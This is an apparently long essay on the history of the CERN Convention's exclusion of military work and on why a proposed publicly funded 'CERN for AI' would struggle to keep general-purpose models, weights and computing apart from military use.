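# The CERN Convention's exclusion of military work and the dual-use problem for a "CERN for AI"

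## What the CERN Convention says about military work, and why

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory outside Geneva, rests on a treaty that European governments agreed in Paris on 1 July 1953 and that took effect on 29 September 1954. One sentence of the treaty bars the organization from military work and requires it to make its results available to everyone. People who want governments to develop AI together now often use CERN as a model. A "CERN for AI" is any of several proposals for a publicly funded, usually multinational laboratory that pools money, computing power and researchers for AI. These proposals often copy CERN's civilian character as well as its shared budget, which raises the question of whether an AI laboratory can stay separate from weapons work as CERN does.

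The doubt arises because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. General-purpose AI models can do many tasks, including ones nobody specifically built them for. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run and adapt it. But nuclear physics was also dual-use in 1950, so CERN's founders faced a version of the same problem. Seifert, who would like to help build a CERN for AI in Europe, starts from the founding of the original.

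The scope of the CERN Convention's ban on military work depends on the rest of the sentence that contains it and on the surrounding articles. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a collection on commitments by universities, laboratories and funders to do only civilian research, opens its preface by quoting the ban without the rest of the sentence.

### The sentence and its surroundings

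Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the organization to pure and fundamental nuclear research and to research "essentially related thereto". The next sentence provides that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires that the results of its experimental and theoretical work be published or "otherwise made generally available".

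The ban on military work and the duty to publish support each other up to a point. Weapons work usually needs secrecy, so a laboratory that has to publish is poorly suited to it. But a defence ministry can read a CERN paper as easily as a university can. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), a history by Kowarski, one of the founding physicists, carries a notice at the front offering any patentable invention in the report for free use by research institutions, manufacturers and others, with no exception for arms manufacturers.

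The French text is equally authoritative but worded differently. In Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), the Dutch government's printing of the treaty in both languages, CERN "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires", meaning that it refrains from any activity for military ends. The English is broader in one respect, because "no concern with" could cover CERN's association with military work done by others, while the French covers CERN's own activity. The English is arguably narrower in another respect, because "requirements" suggests a need that armed forces have stated, and a laboratory could pursue a military end without one. Neither version defines "military".

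Under both versions, whether work is excluded depends on why it is done. A physicist who measures proton collisions to understand protons breaches neither version, even if a weapons designer later finds the measurement useful. This is exclusion by purpose, which forbids work done for a military end, whatever the results could later be used for. Its weakness is that two teams can run the same experiment for different reasons, and an outsider who looks only at the apparatus can't tell them apart.

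The treaty's second kind of barrier is exclusion by subject, which keeps military work out by choosing a field and equipment with little military use. Article II sets a closed list of activities. The 1953 list named two accelerators, machines that drive particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions: a proton synchrotron for energies above ten billion electron-volts and a synchro-cyclotron for about 600 million. It also allowed the necessary apparatus and buildings, theoretical work, cosmic-ray research, and the exchange and training of scientists. Any supplementary programme needed the votes of two-thirds of all member states.

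The members revised this list in an amendment to the Convention that took effect in January 1971. The list now permits one or more laboratories for research on high-energy particles, each with one or more accelerators, and any new programme has to fall within those terms. Under the 1953 wording, a two-thirds vote could arguably have added a small research reactor as fundamental nuclear physics, which is harder to argue under the 1971 wording. The amendment left the English sentence on military work and publication unchanged.

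The exclusion would be difficult to change because Article X requires every member state to accept an amendment in writing. Any one member can therefore block an amendment allowing military work, although decisions about what CERN builds need only a two-thirds vote. Smaller provisions support the exclusion by barring staff from taking instructions from any government and the Director-General from accepting gifts with conditions that conflict with CERN's purposes. But the Convention creates no inspector. CERN's own governing Council vets partner organizations and must approve co-operation with them by a two-thirds vote. Disputes over the treaty's meaning go to the International Court of Justice only if member states bring them.

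The largest gap is in Article III. Members must make it easier for people and technical information to reach CERN, but no state has to share information, or let others share it, if it considers that doing so would harm its security. The military exclusion therefore binds CERN but not its members. Several members, including Switzerland, had atomic bomb programmes at the time, as Strasser (2009) notes in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe*. Their scientists could take home all of CERN's results, even if their governments withheld information from CERN on security grounds.

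### Why CERN got an accelerator and no reactor

In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate and a delegate to UNESCO's general conference in Florence, proposed a resolution encouraging regional research centres. The conference adopted it, and CERN grew out of it. In a 2004 Physics Today article on Rabi, the historian John Krige stresses that the later picture of particle physics as harmless fits that moment poorly. High-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research, so talking about physics meant talking about reactors, bombs and state secrets.

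Rabi often said that his model was Brookhaven, the laboratory on Long Island that nine American universities ran together. Brookhaven was assembling a large accelerator and was about to start up a ten-megawatt research reactor. Rabi wanted Europe to copy the way it organized rival institutions around big equipment, but he insisted that a reactor would wreck any European version, because governments would put national interest first and each would try to protect its own privileged dealings with Washington on atomic matters. Many European physicists assumed that he wanted both machines, and a French group had proposed that combination that spring.

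Rabi recalled that "nuclear energy smelled very much of the military on the one side" and of commerce on the other, which would have led to rivalry (quoted in Krige, *The "Problem of Evil" and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*). He said this in an interview long after the event and may have tidied the story, but it is consistent with the law at the time. Allied occupation law barred German scientists from reactor work, and Rabi wanted West Germany included. According to Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, the French plan for a reactor would necessarily have excluded Germany.

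Rabi did not choose the field alone. Schopper (2005), a former head of CERN, objected in a letter to the same magazine that Rabi's resolution summed up work that European physicists and campaigners for European unity had already done. Kowarski reports that Rabi and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi discussed high-energy physics as the obvious candidate on the eve of the Florence speech. Kowarski also gives the clearest account of why the field was chosen. Atomic energy made governments willing to spend, but it also made them secretive and inclined to work apart. The solution was to pick a field that avoided the "taboos on uranium fission" but was close enough to fission that success would benefit the nations' own programmes.

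Accounts of CERN's founding often leave out that second condition. The founders wanted a science close to the strategic field, rather than the one furthest from the bomb, because that closeness brought in the money. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN*, an essay by a historian of the laboratory, describes the accelerator as a machine with little or no direct use for military applications. The word "direct" is important because it leaves open the possibility of indirect uses.

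Politics as well as physics determined which equipment counted as safe. According to Krige's Physics Today article, in August 1948 the American military government in Germany refused to let scientists in Göttingen have a 30-million-electron-volt betatron, a small accelerator. Less than two years later, Rabi was inviting West Germans to share in a far larger one. American policy had changed because the US government had decided that a recovering Germany inside a united Europe was a better barrier to communism than a punished one. An accelerator counted as civilian partly because, unlike a reactor, it could not make plutonium, and partly because governments had agreed to treat it as civilian.

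CERN's founders thus first limited what the laboratory would study, then barred work for military purposes. When diplomats were discussing a draft convention in early 1953, planning for the two accelerators was well advanced and the programme included no reactor. The members gave up little by promising not to work for the military, because the equipment most useful to their weapons programmes would not be at CERN.

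### Who wanted the exclusion

Switzerland made the promise to do no military work a condition of taking part. Strasser quotes the instructions that the Swiss delegation carried to the UNESCO conference of December 1951, nineteen months before the treaty. The organization had to be open to all European nations, including Eastern ones, and could have no secret activities. It should pursue only scientific and civilian goals. Swiss physicists had asked for much the same because they feared that military interests would take away their control of the research and their freedom to share results. The government, by contrast, was protecting its neutrality. It opposed military research only when done in collaboration with other countries, and it kept its own bomb project.

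Albert Picot, a Geneva politician on the delegation, argued for keeping the negotiations under UNESCO because it was a "glass house" that nobody could suspect of hiding military secrets. He later reassured the Swiss parliament that atomic bombs come out of extremely secret places, and that CERN would not be one. His argument is the best case for pairing the exclusion of military work with the duty to publish, because openness lets outsiders check a promise about purpose that they would otherwise have to take on trust. This check works only against military research that needs to be hidden. The demand that CERN be open to the East was less successful. The negotiators settled on a rule that any state could apply to join but any member could veto the application, which in Krige's words "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity".

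A civilian laboratory also suited American officials because it let them revive West German physics while containing it. German scientists would work under an intergovernmental body that did no weapons research. The officials also expected the United States to benefit from European science. A State Department panel that included Rabi reported in May 1950 that America's proven strength lay in applying discoveries, and Krige concludes that strong basic science in Europe would feed American technology. In 1952 Alan Waterman, director of the National Science Foundation, told a commission on immigration that some of the most vital American weapons stemmed from "open, unclassified fundamental scientific research abroad". He listed radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft among the products of foreign science.

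Waterman was not talking about CERN, and the link between these statements and Rabi's speech is partly Krige's inference, but a reasonable one. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists in war work. Rabi was pleased that Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley was turning to the new weapon: "It is certainly good to see the first team back in". If Americans were leaving basic physics for weapons, it helped to have Europeans doing that physics and publishing the results. Schopper says that Rabi also saw CERN as peaceful compensation for the atomic bomb, and Rabi could have held both views. The 1984 speech that Schopper cites is less definite, crediting the bomb with "a large part in making CERN possible".

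Amaldi, who ran the provisional organization from 1952 to 1954, had more personal reasons. According to the CERN Courier article *Edoardo Amaldi* (2008), his group in Rome dropped its work on fission in 1941 because they suspected it would expose them to recruitment for war research. When he visited the United States in 1946, he found that he could not talk freely about nuclear physics even with Enrico Fermi, his old teacher. He thought this was wrong and bad for science. In a 1958 letter, which his son quotes in CERN Courier's *Edoardo Amaldi and the birth of Big Science* (2025), he held up CERN as the example for a new European space organization, which he said must be "neither military nor linked to any military organisation". The letter is evidence of his general principle, but not of how Article II was drafted.

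Amaldi objected to military control and the secrecy that came with it, but he was not a pacifist. He later admitted that in other circumstances he would have used his skills for the right side in the war, and he promoted the programme that gave Italy its first reactor. François de Rose, the French diplomat who chaired the December 1951 conference, similarly recalled in *Origins* (de Rose, 2014) that the founders wanted to restore complete freedom of communication to a science that military use had closed. He wrote that CERN's statutes deliberately took the opposite course from wartime secrecy.

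Communists in Geneva and Paris did not believe any of this. *The Protest that Never Was* (Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, 2024) describes an anonymous 1953 pamphlet whose French title translates as "A US plan to take control of science". The pamphlet accused the laboratory of shutting out prominent communist physicists such as Frédéric Joliot-Curie and hiring only people loyal to the United States and the West. In Geneva, the Communist party forced a referendum, and one of its leaders claimed that CERN was using Swiss neutrality as cover for military research for the Americans. More than 70 per cent of voters backed CERN.

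The accusation of military research was weak, because the treaty forbade such work and the machines listed for the laboratory were poorly suited to it. The broader suspicion, that the United States expected to benefit from the laboratory, looks more plausible now that historians have read the American papers. The United States could gain from CERN, including in weapons, without asking it to do military work, and nothing in Article II prevented that.

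## How the separation has worked at CERN, and where it has leaked

The Convention creates no inspector, so CERN has to apply the military exclusion itself. It does this when it chooses its research programme, publishes results, sets terms in agreements with outside institutes, and decides which institutes to deal with. John Ellis, a theoretical physicist at King's College London, writes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) that, to his knowledge, CERN has always applied the rule strictly. Ellis was writing to dissuade DESY, the German accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, from admitting military research, so he had a reason to present CERN's record favourably, but he also says where CERN's control is weak.

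### How CERN keeps military work out

The choice of programme probably does the most to keep military work out of CERN, and it does so at the earliest stage. The Council, where each member state has two representatives, decides what CERN builds, with advice from a Scientific Policy Committee of leading physicists. Because this excludes military work by subject, CERN doesn't have to inquire into anyone's motives.

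CERN also requires open access for all its research, and Ellis reports that it has extended the principle to software, hardware and infrastructure. He regards this as a separate obstacle to working with institutes that do military or dual-use research, presumably because they often need to withhold results. But CERN can't control who reads what it publishes, and its *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* concedes that "a mere publication of a technology cannot prohibit [military] use", whereas a contract can.

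CERN therefore normally keeps ownership of the technologies it develops and attaches conditions when a company wants a licence, advice or a joint project. CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) lists "No knowledge transfer for military applications" among its ten general principles. This rule is stricter than the open patent offer in Kowarski's 1961 history. But the policy defines knowledge transfer as something CERN does intentionally, under a written agreement, so an arms company has to accept the ban to get CERN's help but not to read its papers.

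This kind of control also makes CERN somewhat less open. The policy asks staff not to make a promising technology public until CERN has decided whether to protect it, and inventors can wait up to four weeks to hear whether CERN will seek a patent. When earning money conflicts with spreading a technology, CERN prioritizes spreading it. CERN is choosier about donors. Its *Fundraising Ethical Policy* rules out supporters whose main business is weapons or other military industry, or who earn significant income from it.

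The agreements with outside institutes matter because some 12,000 outside researchers, from more than 100 countries, carry out most of the experiments. Most work for institutes in member states, which have accepted the Convention. The others come from countries whose co-operation agreements with CERN limit the use of the results to non-military purposes. On paper, these countries promise more than members do, since the Convention's exclusion binds only the organization. The memoranda of understanding for individual experiments and accelerator projects contain similar wording, which narrows the difference. Still, these promises are a weak restraint because CERN publishes the results for everyone, including institutes that have not agreed to the limit.

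CERN counts visiting researchers as members of its personnel and expects them to follow its code of conduct, which includes its peaceful mission. Ellis admits that it is difficult to check whether they all do.

Vetting is easier to enforce because CERN can decline to sign. Ellis once accompanied a Director-General on a visit to a research group that CERN hoped to work with. While Ellis was out of the room, the hosts mentioned that they worked on military laser systems, and the talks ended. On another occasion an institute approached CERN, and CERN dropped the discussion after its background checks showed that the institute worked on ballistic missiles. Ellis doesn't name the institutes or the countries, so nobody can verify the stories independently. They suggest that CERN considers a partner's other work as well as the proposed project, which fits the broad English wording "no concern with"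 better than the narrower French.

CERN makes an exception for institutes that do some military research behind a fence. Ellis describes a physical fence across the campus between the military groups and their civilian colleagues, and CERN works only with the civilians. This prevents CERN from collaborating with weapons researchers, but they can still read its published results, and they have the same employer as the civilians.

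### Fusion: a subject too close to the line

In 1958 CERN considered taking up fusion research, a field with obvious military connections. *Fusion divided* (Hof 2025) recounts that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had been studying fusion in secret since the early 1950s, mainly to develop thermonuclear weapons. In 1958 they declassified their work on magnetic confinement, which uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma, the hot gas in which atomic nuclei fuse. Many European physicists hoped to join in.

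CERN's managers also had a practical motive. They expected to finish the proton synchrotron within two years and feared losing the engineers who had built it. Plasma physics overlapped with accelerator design. Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six European states, had a large budget and wanted links with CERN. The Director-General, Cornelis Bakker, and the head of the synchrotron project, John Adams, proposed a joint study group.

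When the Scientific Policy Committee discussed the plan in May 1958, the British physicist Patrick Blackett objected that fusion went beyond CERN's basic-research remit and could lead to disputes over patents. Werner Heisenberg, for West Germany, warned that plasma physics would need an expensive new machine. Bakker replied that no co-operation should change CERN's policy of being "a completely open institute". Amaldi, who chaired the committee and also headed Euratom's scientific committee, argued that the group could leave practical applications out of its study, and the committee agreed to go ahead.

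Blackett's objection, as Hof reports it, was about basic research and patents, with no mention of weapons. The limits on CERN's subject matter gave grounds to object to fusion before anyone had to decide whether it counted as "work for military requirements". Amaldi's answer also shows how much those limits still allowed, since almost any applied field has fundamental questions and a laboratory can propose to study only those.

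The stronger opposition came from governments. States outside Euratom blocked the joint plan at the Council in June. Britain, which led Europe in fusion and didn't want to share what it knew, then secured a much weaker version, in which a group would survey the field without doing research and Euratom would send only observers. H. L. Verry, an adviser to the British delegation, said privately that others might see this as "sabotage" of French and Italian interest in collaborating. A week after the Council's decision, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that restored their co-operation on nuclear weapons.

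The study group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959, and its report did not recommend a joint laboratory. That spring Bakker and CERN's other senior managers advised staying out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. In December the Council concluded that CERN no longer had much to contribute, because its own plasma work was ending. Adams went on to direct Britain's new fusion laboratory at Culham.

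Hof gives most weight to British opposition, and the sequence of events supports her. The objectors could reasonably argue that fusion fell outside CERN's remit, but the Scientific Policy Committee had heard that argument and approved the study anyway. Britain's wish to protect its nuclear advantages, including its weapons partnership with the United States, did more than the Convention to keep CERN out of fusion.

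CERN's later conduct also suggests that its remit was flexible. In the 1970s, with Adams again in charge, the senior CERN engineers Kjell Johnsen and Cornelis Zilverschoon explored whether accelerator beams could drive inertial-confinement fusion, the branch that uses laser pulses or particle beams. Inertial confinement is closer to the physics of thermonuclear weapons than magnetic confinement is, and at the time governments had declassified only part of it. In 1977 Euratom set up a study group on the subject that included both men. Critics of the laboratory argued in a 1984 book, *La Quadrature du CERN*, that the Convention was flexible enough to allow applied as well as basic research.

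### Gell-Mann: a clause that binds the organization only

Murray Gell-Mann, who won the 1969 Nobel Prize in Physics, came to CERN as a guest in September 1971. That June, the New York Times had begun publishing the Pentagon Papers, leaked US government documents on the Vietnam War. They showed that JASON, a secret group of scientists advising the Defense Department, had contributed to bombing strategy. According to Hof and colleagues, Gell-Mann had helped draft the plan for a barrier against infiltration along the Ho Chi Minh trail.

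He refused to discuss it. On 13 June 1972 protesters prevented him from lecturing at the Collège de France in Paris. The CERN Staff Association asked him for an explanation and got none. He was due to lecture at CERN a week later, but the laboratory's board of directors postponed the lectures without giving a reason, and held back the announcement so that the association would have no fixed event to protest. He spoke on 25 January 1973, after another last-minute cancellation in December.

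Gell-Mann's presence did not obviously breach the Convention. He had advised the American government, but that advice had nothing to do with his work in Geneva. One could stretch "no concern with" to cover hosting him, but CERN would then have had to question every visitor about outside consulting. The kind of vetting Ellis describes would probably not have flagged him either, because his employer was the California Institute of Technology, and separating departments doesn't separate a physicist's research from the advice he gives elsewhere.

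CERN restricted its staff's political activity. In the summer of 1972 three of its physicists, Jacek Prentki, Daniele Amati and Georges Charpak, drafted a petition urging the governments of CERN's member states to press Washington to stop bombing North Vietnam. It called the destruction there an abuse of modern technology. Between a quarter and a third of CERN's personnel signed. Willibald Jentschke, one of the two Directors-General at the time, let it circulate internally once the text made clear that the signatories were expressing personal views. In November a committee of member-state representatives blocked publication, arguing that it "might constitute a dangerous precedent". CERN's managers even kept the petition out of the staff association's journal.

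They relied on staff rules rather than on the military exclusion. Since 1955 employees had needed the Director-General's approval for political activity, though in 1968 CERN relaxed this to advance notice in most cases. The West German representative also cited the Convention's statement that CERN staff have exclusively international responsibilities. A public stand on Vietnam could also have upset scientific relations with one side or the other. In June 1972 Jentschke had inaugurated equipment that CERN supplied to the Soviet accelerator laboratory at Serpukhov.

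Even so, CERN's neutrality restricted employees who objected to military uses of science, but not a guest who had taken part in them. CERN had to make its experimental results public, but it had no duty to let its staff ask publicly what a visiting physicist had done for his government. In 1972 its managers did what they could to keep that question inside the laboratory.

### Antimatter: basic research with a military reader

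The dual-use problem arose in CERN's own experiments with antimatter. An antiproton is the antiparticle of the proton, and when it meets ordinary matter the two annihilate and release energy. In the mid-1980s CERN had the world's only installation that could both accumulate antiprotons and slow them enough to study at low energy.

From 1983 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization with close ties to the military, studied for the US Air Force how annihilation energy might be used in propulsion, power supply and weapons. According to Gsponer and Hurni's *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)*, RAND concluded in the version of the study it published in 1985 that the United States would not need its own production facility in the near future as long as researchers could bottle antiprotons in Europe and bring them home. Researchers from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory,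 were meanwhile at CERN preparing to trap antiprotons in large numbers. Another American-led team was the first to capture antiprotons, on the night of 17 July 1986, and held them for about ten minutes. Gsponer and Hurni report that the US Air Force sponsored the team's leader.

André Gsponer had worked at CERN under Charpak and co-wrote *La Quadrature du CERN*. He and Jean-Pierre Hurni charged that basic research at CERN was serving a military interest. The official purpose of the trapping experiments was to compare the masses of the proton and the antiproton very precisely, a fundamental question in physics. Gsponer and Hurni argued that the same experiments would also show whether military applications were feasible.

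The quantities of antimatter rule out the cruder version of this charge, that CERN was making weapons material. Gsponer and Hurni give CERN's production rate as 10^7 antiprotons a second and estimate that a weapon would need about a microgram of antimatter. An antiproton has a mass of about 1.7 × 10^-24 grams, so a microgram contains about 6 × 10^17 of them. CERN would have needed roughly 1,900 years to make that many, even without losing any. Gsponer and Hurni put the minimum rate for military use at 10^13 a second, a million times CERN's rate, which would yield a microgram in about 17 hours.

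At a colloquium in October 1985, Carlo Rubbia, a Nobel laureate at CERN who later became its Director-General, spoke of producing a nanogram of antimatter a day. That rate is about 700 times the one Gsponer and Hurni give, so the two figures can't be used in the same calculation. Rubbia also speculated about using antimatter as fuel for a trip to Mars. Robert Klapisch, the director of research, expected that within three or four years CERN could send a bottle of 10^8 to 10^9 antiprotons to another laboratory by truck. Producing that many would take 10 to 100 seconds at Gsponer and Hurni's rate, and a microgram would fill at least 600 million such bottles.

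A bottle that size would still be enough for experiments, which is the stronger part of the charge. RAND wanted measurements and techniques from CERN long before it needed any quantity of antimatter, and its reliance on European antiprotons is documented. Gsponer and Hurni also offer weaker evidence. They were due to speak at a conference in Madrid in the summer of 1986, where Los Alamos scientists also planned to present work on antimatter. The Americans withdrew ten days beforehand without a convincing explanation. Gsponer and Hurni infer that Washington had recognized the work's military importance, which is possible, but the withdrawal doesn't prove it.

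By Gsponer and Hurni's account, Charpak responded with ridicule, using a 1997 book on nuclear energy and weapons to dismiss the concern about antimatter weapons in *La Quadrature du CERN* as the worry of "illuminati". This left the argument unanswered. CERN's defenders could have made a better case by replying that the gap in production was enormous and that a mass comparison is basic research whoever pays for it.

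The second reply is weak because the Convention excludes work by its purpose but doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The experimenters wanted to know whether two particles have the same mass, while the Air Force wanted to know whether antimatter was worth pursuing. CERN had no reason to object if it considered only the experiment, but it had reason to hesitate if it considered the sponsor and the home laboratory, as Ellis's stories about lasers and missiles suggest it now does. If CERN has always applied the rule strictly, the presence of researchers from a nuclear weapons laboratory is hard to explain, unless CERN regarded them as coming from the laboratory's civilian side.

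Because CERN published its results, outsiders could use them to warn about military uses. In August 1985, Gsponer and Hurni published their own estimate, based on CERN's results, of how much antimatter a weapon would need.

### Adversaries at the same laboratory

The strongest practical argument for the military exclusion is the range of people it has allowed CERN to bring together. Ellis lists research teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, Iran and the United States, and until recently Russia and Ukraine. He says that avoiding any military association played a key role in making CERN a global centre. According to *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2024), co-operation with Soviet scientists began a year after CERN's founding. Russian institutes later helped to build the detectors of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, and part of one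 detector is made of brass from melted-down Russian navy shells.

The arrangement survived the Cold War but not Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 CERN suspended Russia's observer status (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024). In December 2023 the Council decided to let its co-operation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. These agreements renew automatically every five years unless one side gives notice. Co-operation would end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023). According to Swissinfo, more than 400 researchers were affected.

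The Council gave the invasion as its reason and did not accuse the institutes of breaking the non-military terms of their agreements. When CERN first announced its intention in June 2022, it recalled that its founders had wanted to bring nations together for the peaceful pursuit of science. Ali and colleagues, Ellis among them, appealed to the same tradition in opposing the decision. They objected that it cut off scientists, including many who opposed the war, from data and equipment they had contributed to, and that other countries would hesitate to invest in CERN. A promise to do only civilian research didn't settle whether a laboratory should go on working with institutes in a country that had invaded its neighbour.

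CERN made one exception and kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organization in Dubna, near Moscow. However, CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* notes that the restrictions of March 2022 remain in force.

### How much of this was due to the clause

The military exclusion most clearly changed the outcome for the laser and missile groups. CERN's choice of subject would not have kept them out, since CERN and each group saw enough common ground to begin talking. The licence terms also depend on the exclusion, because a company can find military uses for a detector or magnet that CERN built for pure physics.

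In the larger cases, other things mattered more than the Convention's exclusion of military work. National rivalry and the limits on CERN's subject matter kept it out of fusion. In the antimatter case, nobody turned the Los Alamos researchers away, but a weapon would have required a production rate a million times higher. CERN has also given up little by refusing military partners, because its member governments fund it and have had other laboratories for their weapons work.

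DESY is a rough comparison for CERN. Its X-ray source serves research on materials and biological molecules, which is closer to practical use than most of CERN's work, and its commitment to peaceful research rests on its own guiding principles. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion about whether that restriction was still appropriate, and opponents started a petition against changing it. CERN's directors can't change their restriction themselves, because any member state can block an amendment to the Convention. DESY differs from CERN in both its legal commitment and its research, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The treaty probably makes CERN's commitment more durable than DESY's, but it has never been tested by member governments that wanted to use CERN's accelerators for military research.

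## Why general-purpose AI is harder to separate from military use

CERN has kept military work out for seventy years with little enforcement, largely because of the kind of science it does. Its results are far from any application, its accelerators have little military use, its papers contain little that an army could act on, and nobody can copy an accelerator and take it away. General-purpose AI differs on all four points.

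A measurement of colliding protons would need years of further engineering before it could help a weapon, if it ever could. A language model is usable as soon as training ends, and an intelligence officer can use it to summarize reports just as an insurance clerk can. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". They want to protect civilian research from military secrecy, which gives them a reason to stress how small the gap is. But they also list 26 military systems, from drones to battlefield planning software, and report that many such systems rely on models and tools from civilian research.

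Confining an AI laboratory to fundamental research, as Article II confines CERN, would not separate its work from military use. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, argue that AI researchers share responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. They cite a study by Widder and colleagues of the US Defense Department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023. Even in programmes for "basic research", proposals seemed to do better if they matched the department's objectives, and some calls asked for projects that would train students for defence work. The CERN Convention specifies the subject of the laboratory's fundamental research and lists its machines, but in AI "fundamental" describes little more than the research's time horizon.

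The equipment is no easier to separate into civilian and military. An accelerator is poorly suited to most other jobs, but a data centre full of AI chips can train a translation model one week and a model that picks out targets in satellite images the next. An inspector couldn't tell which by looking at the hardware. CERN's founders could leave out reactors and still have a science to pursue, but a laboratory for general-purpose AI needs the chips to do its work.

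The biggest difference may be that AI models can be copied. CERN's largest accelerator fills a 27-kilometre tunnel, and an army can't get one by reading the papers about it. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has a working model. They still need a lot of hardware to run a large model, and they lack some of what the people who trained it know, but they have far more than anyone could take from CERN.

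### How far military and civilian uses can be told apart

Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, yet governments have agreed on limits for warships, missiles and nuclear materials. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why governments succeeded with some technologies and failed with others.

One factor is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on a technology's physical features, whether its civilian and military versions develop along the same path, where and how states deploy them, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart.

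The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration makes inspection dangerous for the state that allows it, because an inspector checking one use can learn about many others, including weapons that the agreement doesn't cover. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, states need close inspection, but it is too dangerous for them to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

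They tested the idea on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. These are typical examples:

| | Few uses | Many uses in both sectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements met few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

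Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why so many states accepted inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, though cyber weapons were. In their 2023 conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. They expect that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and that states will refuse to let inspectors into systems that so many of their other capabilities depend on. This is a prediction, not a finding, and it concerns treaties between rivals rather than rules inside a laboratory.

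CERN could do without the sensitive part of nuclear technology, but the sensitive part of general-purpose AI is its general ability. Verification would also be a problem, according to the framework, because members of a CERN for AI would have to let one another inspect their armed forces' computer systems to check that none of them was using a shared model for military purposes.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate what others do with AI than to limit who has it. They concede that under this approach, nobody can respond until the damage is done.

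### A model that finds flaws in software

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave a few major technology companies access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could secure their software first, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

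To attack software, someone has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. A defender seems to need only to find the flaw, since anyone who knows where it is can repair it. A laboratory might therefore hope to keep its model civilian by training it to find flaws but not to exploit them.

The evidence on Mythos Preview suggests that this division would be hard to make. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI treats the two skills separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

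Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

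The clearest gain in those results was in attacking skill, but defenders benefited from it too. A model that can build a working exploit can show that a suspected flaw is real, which Epoch AI thinks is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. Two of the companies with access, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, found that it could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, so they knew which minor flaws to repair first. A laboratory that removed its model's ability to build exploits would also make the model less useful for defence.

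Suppose that a CERN for AI used public money to train such a model to repair the software that hospitals and power companies depend on, with no military partner and no staff who wanted to help an army. The project would comply with both the English and the French wording of CERN's military exclusion, but an armed force that obtained the model could use it to break into an enemy's networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. A shortfall in production separates antimatter from military use, but it would not do the same for this model.

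Asking users about their purpose wouldn't reliably separate civilian from military use either. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies and governments around the world were seeking access to such models to learn what they would face once attackers had the models. An armed force preparing an attack could give the same defensive reason.

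### Publishing the weights

CERN's exclusion of military work and its duty to publish its results mostly support each other, but for general-purpose AI they conflict. If a laboratory publishes a model's weights, any army can download them, but if it withholds them for that reason, it starts to resemble the closed institutions that CERN's founders wanted to avoid.

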